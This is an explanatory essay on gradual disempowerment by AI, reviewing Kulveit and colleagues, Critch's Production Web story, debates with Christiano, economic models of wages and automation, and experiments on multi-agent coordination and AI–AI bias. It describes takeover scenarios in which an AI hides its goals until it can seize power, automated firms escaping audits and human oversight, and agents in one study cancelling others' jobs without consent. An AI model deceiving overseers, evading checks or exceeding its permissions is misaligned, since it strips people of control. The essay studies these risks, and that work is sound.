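# Gradual disempowerment without a strategic AI planner

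## What gradual disempowerment is, and what counts as a planner

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people lose their influence over economies, states and cultures step by step, perhaps irreversibly, without any AI system seizing power. The individual steps would look ordinary. A manufacturer lets an AI system choose its suppliers because rivals that already do so buy faster and cheaper. A ministry lets an AI system screen benefit claims and clears an eight-month backlog. A family lets one handle the weekly shop and the insurance renewals, which frees two evenings. Each has a good reason and could take the decision back next month. The worry is that after many millions of such handovers, taking a decision back will be hard and few people will remember how to make it.

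*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today because people steer them on purpose and because they cannot run without people. AI that replaces human work and thinking weakens both safeguards. The process continues through competitive delegation, in which people hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise fall behind rivals who do. Losses in one domain then spread to others, since money buys political influence and governments set economic rules. The change is incremental, but it ends with people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines eventually compete with people in almost every role, including companionship.

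*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sketches a sequence of events. A financial firm does well with an AI that trades better than human traders, and its competitors copy it. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI advisers, and the share price falls. Officials find that they don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. The systems visibly drift away from what is good for people only after this. They drift because they pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as clicks in place of usefulness.

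A takeover, unlike gradual disempowerment, depends on the AI's own intentions. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that AI far beyond human ability would very probably pursue goals, very probably the wrong ones, and that building it would be lethally dangerous. In the usual story, such a system deceives people about its goals until it is strong enough to win, and then seizes power. Gradual disempowerment needs only what Kulveit and colleagues describe as "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, goes further in separating the two dangers, arguing that AI agents are for now too unreliable for a takeover, but that most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around them. Skorburg worries about this rebuilding.

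Single-system alignment, in which each AI system does what its own developer, owner or user wants and approves, would prevent the usual AI takeover scenario. Kulveit and colleagues think it is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because every system can faithfully follow its local instructions while the institutions issuing them drift away from everyone else's interests.

The idea of gradual disempowerment is older than its name. It appears in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), and Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023). Kulveit and colleagues presented a conference version of their paper on it, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in July 2025. By October 2026, CBS News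 had covered the idea for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

### Human influence and how people could lose it

Human influence, in this literature, is the ability to command resources and to change what large institutions do. Kulveit and colleagues trace it to two sources, explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control is deliberate steering through actions such as voting, regulating, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, service or attention. For example, a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its workforce healthy and educated even in a year without an election. Kulveit and colleagues observe that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They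 use "alignment" loosely to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, and do not claim that present institutions are just.

Either source can fail while the other survives, at least for a time. For example, a state can still hold elections on schedule when it no longer needs its voters for anything else.

Losses also come in degrees. In relative disempowerment, people keep or gain wealth and comfort but lose their share of influence. The economy may grow fast, crime may be low and public services may work, while a rising share of economic activity serves purposes that no person chose. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural version with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before, but whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure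 even basic needs or freedoms. Machines might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or they might live under laws that they cannot follow without an AI system to interpret them.

In the philosophy paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power *over* someone, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power *to* do things, the ability to act in a broad range of ways. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power over oneself. A coach who drills a willing basketball team, for example, has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and other people in it. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole, when people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

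Relative disempowerment is close to disenfranchisement without incapacitation, while absolute disempowerment involves both. Either can happen without domination. For example, a market can stop producing affordable housing without anyone giving people orders, though a self-serving automated state would give them orders.

Bales also argues that people do not necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it. Domination requires a loser by definition, but someone can gain the power to do things without making anyone else worse off: a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer grows rich, and other people grow healthier. Anyone making the case for gradual disempowerment therefore has to show how growing machine capability takes something away from people, for instance by using up scarce land and energy, or by ending institutions' need for them. Showing that people's share of influence falls is not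 enough, because shares always sum to one and any new participant lowers everyone else's, as men's share of the vote fell when women gained the vote.

### When the loss would be an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would be horrible but, in Bostrom's terms, endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. The definition covers slow harms as well as sudden ones. Bostrom calls the slow cases "whimpers", in which a civilisation develops far beyond the present one but evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until little of what people value remains. This might take a very long time, and Bostrom warns that it could prove impossible to stop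 once it starts, in which case early choices would determine the outcome.

Gradual disempowerment has to be both lasting and large to qualify. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would last because the process disables the means of reversing it. Strikes lose their force when employers can do without the strikers, as do protests when a state can predict and prevent them. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the harm would be large. Human flourishing takes a substantial amount of the world's resources, and under absolute disempowerment a population without influence might not keep them and, in the extreme case, might die out. Under relative disempowerment, humanity would lose potential even if nobody's standard of living fell, because it could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing.

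Some people would not count that as a catastrophe. Bales imagines a humanity that keeps most of the Earth and flourishes there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would have no say in nearly everything that happens, but Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, since that depends partly on whether it would be bad. One reason 80,000 Hours gives for doubting that the problem is pressing is that such a future might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. Humanity might even decide one day to cede the future to AI systems it considered worthy descendants. 80,000 Hours describes the risk as a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse, possibly to systems with no conscious experience.

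That is a good objection to drifting into the arrangement, but it does not show that every outcome of drifting would be terrible. Lasting absolute disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe on almost any view. Relative disempowerment would be one only if steering the long-run future matters in itself, or if comfort without influence turns out to be insecure.

### What "planning" can mean

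Takeover stories depend on strategic planning against people. A strategic planner models people's likely responses and chooses a long sequence of actions to gain or keep power over them. Christiano describes how such a planner might gain influence by being useful and looking as harmless as possible, then stop cooperating during a war or a natural disaster, when people can no longer recover from the failure.

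Task planning is working out the steps of an assigned job, with no aim beyond the job. Alexander imagines a battery manufacturer that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines, each time because it is good for profits. The software that replaces the chief executive would have to order materials before the production run and book trucks before the batteries were finished. This takes foresight, sometimes a lot, but the software need not plan how to stop people from interfering.

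Some effects look planned but come only from feedback or selection. Alexander mentions a book about fly genetics whose price accidentally rose past $20 million because two pricing programs kept reacting to each other. Suppose one seller's program always charges 0.99 times the rival's price, and the rival's program always charges 1.25 times the first seller's. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $30 book passes $20 million on the sixty-third round. Neither program contains a forecast or a target. Similarly, when many firms try many methods and the unprofitable ones close, selection can leave survivors that look as if someone had built them for profit.

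Critch calls one important class of these cases robust agent-agnostic processes, meaning social processes that continue whichever agents carry out their steps. Critch's examples are wars and economies, which go on when a single general or trader is replaced. The generals and traders still plan, but the process doesn't depend on any particular planner.

Kulveit and colleagues deny that AI systems need to plan against people, but not that they need to plan tasks, as software that manages a supply chain or drafts legislation surely must. Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of planning in Christiano's slow scenario, where machine learning gets better at reaching goals that are easy to measure until human reasoning no longer steers society. The systems in this scenario don't plot against anyone, but they are not simple. For example, Christiano describes building a predictive model of a voter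 and then searching for actions that will win the vote. A program that did this would model people's responses, as a strategic planner does, but for a short assigned goal. A comment on the discussion forum LessWrong warns in its title that the systems in this scenario are neither "narrow" nor "non-agentic". The summary of the debate under which it appears instead distinguishes systems that take adversarial action to gain control from systems that are just trying to do their jobs very well.

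"Myopic" and "narrow" name two different limitations. A myopic system optimises only for the present step or task and gives no weight to later effects. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding its results, designers often write the objective as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the future. A myopic system has γ = 0. A narrow system is competent at one kind of task only. A chess program is narrow but looks many moves ahead. A chatbot that can discuss anything, but aims only at a pleasing answer to the current message, is myopic without being narrow.

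Bales uses "broad" and "narrow" to describe the scope of a system's goals, not its range of skills. A stock-trading system with a broad goal tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. One with a narrow goal tries to advise on a single trade within the next minute. Bales argues that systems with only narrow goals would have little reason to control civilisation, or to gather so many resources that people were deprived of theirs, and so finds radical disempowerment much more plausible if some systems have broad goals. Bales acknowledges an exception in the footnotes, where many systems that each take a little might together take too much, as locusts strip an area of vegetation, but sets it aside because the interactions of many systems would need a paper of their own. Gradual disempowerment without a strategic planner would be such a case, with people themselves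 handing over much of what they lose.

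## How competition pushes people to hand over decisions

Ten firms each pay people to check what their AI systems decide. A firm that drops this human review gains 3 units, because it saves on salaries and acts faster. It also makes the whole market a little less reliable, so every firm, itself included, loses 0.5 units.

Suppose x of the other nine firms drop review. A firm that keeps review ends at −0.5x, and a firm that drops it ends at 3 − 0.5 − 0.5x, or 2.5 − 0.5x. Dropping review is therefore 2.5 units better whatever the other firms do, which economists call a dominant strategy. But if all ten firms drop review, each ends at 3 − (10 × 0.5) = −2, compared with 0 if they had all kept it.

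Firms that drop review gain at first. The first to do so ends at 2.5, while the others lose only 0.5 each. When five firms have dropped it, those five are still 0.5 ahead of where they began. At six they break even, and from the seventh on every firm is worse off than at the start. Once all ten have dropped it, a firm that restores review alone falls from −2 to −4.5. The firms can end up in this position even if all ten managers work out these figures in advance.

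The example assumes that the firms can't make a binding agreement, that there is no regulator and that they deal with one another only once. A single owner of all ten firms would keep review, because dropping it in one firm gains 3 units but loses 5 across the group. A fine of more than 2.5 units for dropping review would also lead each firm to keep it. Repeated dealings could have the same effect without any authority. Suppose the firms choose every month, and each will drop review for good as soon as any other does. The first firm to drop it gains 2.5 units once and then loses 2 every month. If γ is the weight a firm puts on each month relative to the one before, dropping review first is worthwhile only when 2.5 > 2γ/(1 − γ), or when γ is below about 0.56. Most firms give next month more weight than that, so they could all keep review, provided that they can see who has dropped it.

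The outcome also depends on the number of firms and the size of the gains and harms. With five firms and the same gains and costs, each would end 0.5 ahead if all of them dropped review. With ten, each firm benefits from dropping review but all end up worse off when they all do it, only if the gain from a handover is larger than the firm's own share of the harm (0.5) and smaller than the total harm to all ten (5). The managers don't count harm to anyone outside the ten firms.

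Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, derive a trap of this kind for layoffs, where the shared cost is lost custom. In their model, firms replace workers with AI, and the laid-off workers buy less from every firm. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, s, but bears only its share of the lost demand, ℓ/N, where N is the number of firms. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate k. The firm therefore automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas the fraction that would maximise the firms' joint profits is (s − ℓ)/k. The excess is

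ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of competitors.

In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of a wage, so the saving from replacing a worker, s, is 0.7 of a wage. Workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost pay, so the industry's lost sales per replaced worker, ℓ, are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of a wage. Ten firms would then automate (0.7 − 0.035)/(0.7 − 0.35) = 1.9 times as much as would be best for their owners.

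AI in this model is only a cheaper way of doing a task, with no goals or foresight, while the firms foresee the outcome exactly. The model shows how competition can lead even well-informed people to automate more than is good for anyone, including the owners. This result depends on ℓ, because the excess automation would vanish if displaced workers recovered all their income. A society can also automate too many jobs without losing control of its companies.

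### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates a RAAP with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the path and the people behind follow, but they can swap places without changing where the group eats. Critch adds that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

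The ten firms are in a similar position. If one firm appoints a manager devoted to human review, the other nine still gain by dropping review, and that firm's owners lose 2.5 units a round until they replace the manager. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not stop a process like this, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which companies compete.

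### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration is a story called the Production Web, which begins with the premise that AI can plan. Technology companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that hold back from using it fall behind.

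The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest. The ones in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually the group needs nothing from other companies. One member develops an assistant that can do software engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

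People are pleased at first, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies now pursue whatever objectives early training happened to put into large, opaque networks, and these objectives only loosely match "maximizing production". The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. Courts can't help much, since competition law is based on harm to consumers and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs and can't stop the companies. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until people can no longer survive.

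Critch then retells the story with different agents taking the steps.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Banks | Companies stop using them | Companies stop using them | Some banks automate to keep up |
| Governments | Lose track of the companies | Lose track of the companies | Demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules relax them or decline |
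| Ending | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

Critch treats competitive pressure as a control loop to explain why the outcome is the same whoever automates first. A thermostat, for example, brings a room back to the set temperature whichever window someone opens. In the Production Web, a company that keeps a slow human step loses business, and then it either automates the step or shrinks. In version 1c, the same pressure acts on countries. If the loop is strong enough, an observer can predict that people will leave the process without knowing whether managers or engineers will leave first.

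The three versions don't prove that the loop is strong enough to disempower people. Critch wrote all three, and regulators fail in each. He states this premise openly, writing that it doesn't matter how or when governments fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually". If governments kept up, the same competition might only produce cheap goods. Critch also notes that rivals have sometimes raced to improve safety standards, and that some robust processes protect people.

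A faster version of the story, 1d, contains strategic behaviour like that in takeover stories. Automated organisations publish selected news to win public favour and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Versions 1a to 1c include no such campaign, although the companies' facilities still end up "well-defended" by unexplained means.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies AI risks by who is accountable, and puts a Production Web under "diffusion of responsibility". The same category includes the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off US shares within minutes. People were able to reverse the crash. In *TASRA*'s version of the Production Web story, companies learn their aims by imitating human business leaders, so they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The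 ending is also less certain. People might manage a shutdown but cause decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine, or they might end up at war with the companies.

Critch and Russell break the story into four steps. First, AI spreads while it is helping its users. People then hand over control because companies compete to work faster internally and to close deals faster, which leads them to prefer partners that are also fully automated. Next, people fail to agree on when to slow down. Finally, the automated companies supply one another so completely that neither production nor sales gives them a reason to protect people.

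The ten-firm example covers the pressure to work faster. Because it rules out agreements between the firms, it assumes that they fail to slow down rather than explaining why. It also doesn't cover the preference for automated partners, or explain why companies that no longer need people would harm their human owners.

### Would firms that serve their shareholders let this happen?

Christiano raised the question of ownership in the comments under Critch's post. If every firm's AI did what its shareholders wanted, firms would still automate fully, trade with other automated firms and reinvest most of their earnings, since that makes shareholders richer. But the earnings would still belong to the shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean water. Competition explains why firms produce a lot, but not why they would stop paying their owners, or why machines able to secure electricity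 for factories wouldn't also secure oxygen for people. An aligned automated chief executive would also warn the board. Christiano therefore thought the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned.

Critch answered by describing how a company's board stops meeting with its automated chief executive. At first the system checks in regularly, and the board's corrections keep it close to what the board wants. Then the board notices that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as an obstacle. Critch considers this a failure of bargaining among people who each got roughly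 what they asked for.

Christiano didn't accept that such a system counts as aligned. To him, a system that keeps a board content with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. The two disagree partly about what "aligned" means, but also about how difficult checking in would be. Another commenter suggested that Critch pictures check-ins that remain quick and easy but are still too slow for a race, while Christiano pictures check-ins that become difficult as systems grow more capable. Better alignment methods would remove most of the danger in Christiano's picture, but in Critch's, companies would have those methods and not take the time to use them.

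Christiano also argued that people can spend money on looking after others without falling far behind their competitors. Christiano estimated that if investors on average save 99% of their income and you save only 95%, spending the rest on human welfare, your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, your share falls less, to 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or 69% of what it was. You would be thousands of times richer and still have most of your influence. This argument assumes that people's ownership of capital stays secure.

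Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but thought that ignoring human values could give a real advantage early on. For example, two rival cultures might both care about people, but a group that cares only about efficiency could grow inside one and make it richer. The other culture could keep up most easily by copying the group, so such groups would spread through both. Christiano asked why people who care about human welfare and invest just as hard would lose to this group. He also asked for a concrete case of industries in two countries cooperating better than the countries do. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, which is possible, but human companies can do that too.

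### Do small misalignments add up?

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. In his view, a society of almost perfectly aligned systems might preserve almost nothing that people want, because small imperfections can compound. One to the power of a million is 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Critch's arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the errors multiply, with each of a million decisions preserving 99.99% of whatever the previous one left of what people want. If each decision instead affects only its own small piece of business, a million of them lose 0.01% of the total value, the same fraction that each decision loses of its own piece.

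The errors must also push in the same direction and go uncorrected. If each one raises or lowers the result by 0.01% at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical drift after a million steps is 0.01% × √1,000,000, or about 10%. If people restore full alignment after every thousand decisions, alignment never falls below 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%.

The figure can also be read as the chance that a million decisions all go well when each has a 0.01% chance of failing. This assumes the failures are independent. If all the systems shared a flaw and failed together, the chance that nothing goes wrong would be 99.99%, but a failure would be enormous. If failures were independent, about a hundred of the million decisions would go wrong, which would be a catastrophe only if a single bad decision could cause one.

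The calculation shows what happens if small misalignments build on one another, err in the same direction and go uncorrected. It doesn't show that small misalignments are fatal without those conditions. Competition might plausibly make them err in the same direction, since every firm is under pressure to favour speed, and they would go uncorrected if boards dropped their check-ins. But whether boards would drop them is the point in dispute, so the figure can't be used as evidence that they would.

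Critch doesn't show that the early advantage is large, that boards couldn't agree to keep a cheap safeguard, or that the resulting errors compound. Christiano doesn't show that alignment will be good enough to serve shareholders' real interests between meetings, or that firms will wait until it is. Even if he is right, shareholders would be better protected than people who own nothing. Both arguments rely on a guess about how AI systems working for different people will deal with one another. Several commenters thought that if each system were aligned with its own user, the systems could reach the missing agreements themselves.

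### One agent for each person, or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well current systems find such compromises. They built 77 scenarios in which several people share something scarce: an overnight computing budget, a software release with a deadline, a full clinic calendar, or a group food order or booking. In one arrangement a single AI agent served everybody, and in another each person had a separate agent that could message the others. The researchers ran up to five models in each setting, usually 20 times per scenario. They chose tasks that a single model could handle, so that differences would come from coordination.

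The single agent did better in all four settings. The table gives average results for two models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
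| Software release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent followed it about twice as often as the teams did.

Some agents failed by not taking part. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group judged by total output might come to tolerate it.

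Many failures had more ordinary causes. In at least 94% of completed group-order runs, the agent that placed the order was sent a message with the special request, but it had that message in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

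These results count against the assumption that helpful agents will coordinate well just because each serves its own user. They also show that simple rules can close much of the gap. But someone has to be able to set those rules, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own may have no one who can. Ten competing firms without a regulator also have no one to set rules for all of them.

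The experiment didn't test whether competition pushes people to hand over decisions. No agent or user gained by removing human review, nobody went out of business, and each run was a separate episode with no reputation to protect. The single agent also received every user's request directly, which competing companies would rarely allow. Using one agent for everyone would not obviously leave people with more influence either, since they would all depend on the same system.

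### Do language models prefer text by language models?

If automated buyers favour automated sellers, people have another reason to hand over their work. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for this preference. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had each model write its own version of every text. The researchers then paired human-written texts with model-written versions, presented each pair as if they described different items, and asked the models which item to recommend. They showed each pair in both orders.

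Models might prefer machine-written text because it is better, so the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 wrote the machine version, models chose the product it described 89% of the time, and people chose it 36% of the time. The figures were 78% and 61% for papers, and 70% and 58% for films. With text by GPT-3.5, the gap was smaller for products (66% and 29%) and papers (60% and 49%), and it disappeared for films (56% and 57%).

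The human comparison is small, with only 13 research assistants and six for each kind of text. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, also questioned whether the models were discriminating by identity, since they had no information about who wrote the texts and may have been responding only to style. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that a preference for the style would hurt people just as much, for example when they lose a sale because of it. They count any preference beyond that of human judges as bias, whatever the reason for it.

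A later paper, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), supports the explanation from style. Żatuchin rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and tested whether models favoured their own writing over that of other models. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may well be zero. The general preference for machine-written text remained, with every model choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Many choices also depended on which text came first, but because each pair appeared in both orders, this pushed the totals towards 50% and would tend to hide a preference.

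If customers shop through AI assistants that favour the style of AI-written text, a seller who writes listings by hand loses business to one who lets a model write them. This pressure doesn't require any model to recognise an ally or aim to benefit machines. Once every seller uses a model, none gains an advantage from it, but any seller who stops would lose business. Laurito and colleagues describe the price of the writing software as a tax on people who want to be considered at all. They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI businesses might come to deal mostly with one another.

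The experiment is better evidence for the tax than for that future. A company choosing a supplier compares prices, delivery times and past performance, but these models chose between two descriptions of the same thing. All five models are also much older than those now in use. A closer test of the Production Web would let current models choose between human and automated suppliers with different prices and reliability, and measure how much extra they would pay for an automated one.

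## Why institutions serve people, and what changes when they need them less

Competition can explain why a firm stops employing people. It doesn't explain why an economy would stop feeding them, or why a government would stop listening to them. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain this with six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures shape everyone's future and serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
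2. They serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, and they run on human work and thought.
3. If they come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and what they produce might drift away from what people want.
4. They already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Drift in one of them can make the others worse, since money can buy policy and policy can make money.
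6. If they all drift far enough, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Someone could accept all six claims and still think the outcome unlikely, because claims 3 to 5 describe what might happen and claim 6 describes what would follow if the drift were large. To forecast the outcome, Kulveit and colleagues need to show that institutions serve people less as they need people less, and that this would happen in several domains at once.

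### Wages, spending and skills

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has been about 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how the two are connected. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because someone pays them to work. None of the suppliers has to care about the customers. If machines did most of the work, wages would no longer be people's main source of money. Unless people got money some other way, firms would have less reason to make what people want.

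People can lose most of their share of an economy's income without getting poorer. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the share going to wages falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, so if prices and the number of workers stay the same, workers can buy two-thirds more. But capital owners' income rises from 40 to 900. A firm that ignores workers' tastes now gives up about a tenth of its potential market, down from more than half.

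In this example, output must grow at least sixfold to keep total wages from falling, because labour's share falls to a sixth of what it was. What workers want to buy also matters. If the price of land rises tenfold along with output, total wages would buy only 10 plots, down from 60. Workers could buy more machine-made goods, but much less of things like land that machines can't make. In this way, relative disempowerment could become absolute even while the economy boomed.

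People may also stop learning skills before machines can do the work, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a course costs $40,000 and raises a worker's pay by $5,000 a year. A worker who expects a machine to take over the job in six years would expect to lose $10,000 by taking the course. If enough people skip it, employers run short of skilled staff and buy machines sooner, which makes the workers' expectation more likely to come true. But the shortage also raises the pay of anyone who did train, so some people should return to training for as long as machines can't do the job.

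### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform every task that people can. They divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do more of them as computing improves. The tasks complement one another, so having plenty of machines makes the tasks that still need people more valuable.

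Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. When K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), labour is scarce, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. Otherwise, some people do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

A simple case shows how wages change. Take one unit of labour, set general productivity to 1, and let the tasks be moderately hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Korinek and Suh's formulas then reduce to

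Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

w = Y²(1 − Φ)²

where Y is output and w is the wage. With ten units of capital, they give these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because machines free people to concentrate on the remaining tasks, which increases total output. But this also crowds more labour into each of those tasks. When machines can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much labour as at the start, and when they can do 90%, each gets ten times as much. Past about 70%, the crowding outweighs the gain in output and wages fall. Labour's share of output falls throughout, so wages alone would not show the decline until they began to drop.

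The table holds capital fixed, but automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, which makes labour scarce again. With 100 units of capital instead of ten, the wage at 90% automation would be about 31 rather than 1.2. Wages therefore depend on how fast people build new capital compared with how fast automation spreads.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If that takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth version, machines take over many tasks quickly but leave a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start growing again around year nine, once there is enough capital.

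With the values in these simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If there are always some tasks that machines can't do, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages can therefore fall just because automation is fast, even if it is never complete, as Korinek points out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

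These results depend heavily on other assumptions. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. But automated research could raise productivity so fast that wages grow too. A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest. Holding back enough automation would keep wages growing, but would eventually mean giving up almost all of the output the economy could have produced.

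The machines in this model have no goals and only have to do the tasks, so the model is useful for showing how an economy could stop needing human work without any AI planning against people. But it has a single representative household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When the household's wages collapse, its total income is 11 times what it was at the start. Whether real people would lose income or influence depends on who owns the machines.

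### Could people live off what they own?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people would keep their economic power because they own capital and AI systems don't. If nobody earns wages any more, all income comes from capital and goes to people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them little to save or spend. If they earned more than that, people could tax the income at over 50%. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated, but still owned by people. In the example above, all 900 of capital income would still go to people.

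Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, challenges this kind of argument with the history of landed aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, they controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was land. They were ideally placed to pay for factories and railways. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force at best, and in many countries this happened without violence.

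Millidge gives several reasons why landowners didn't capture all of the new industrial wealth. It came from kinds of capital they didn't understand. They couldn't buy a share of the whole economy, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money. A landowner who didn't know what a factory would earn couldn't set a rent that took all of its profit, so the industrialist kept some and reinvested it. Investors also have little control over managers who understand the business better than they do.

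Small losses can compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they still have half of it after 69 rounds. If they lose half of it each time, they have 3% of the original share after five. Millidge thinks existing owners probably captured less than half of the new value in the Industrial Revolution, and probably capture less than half today.

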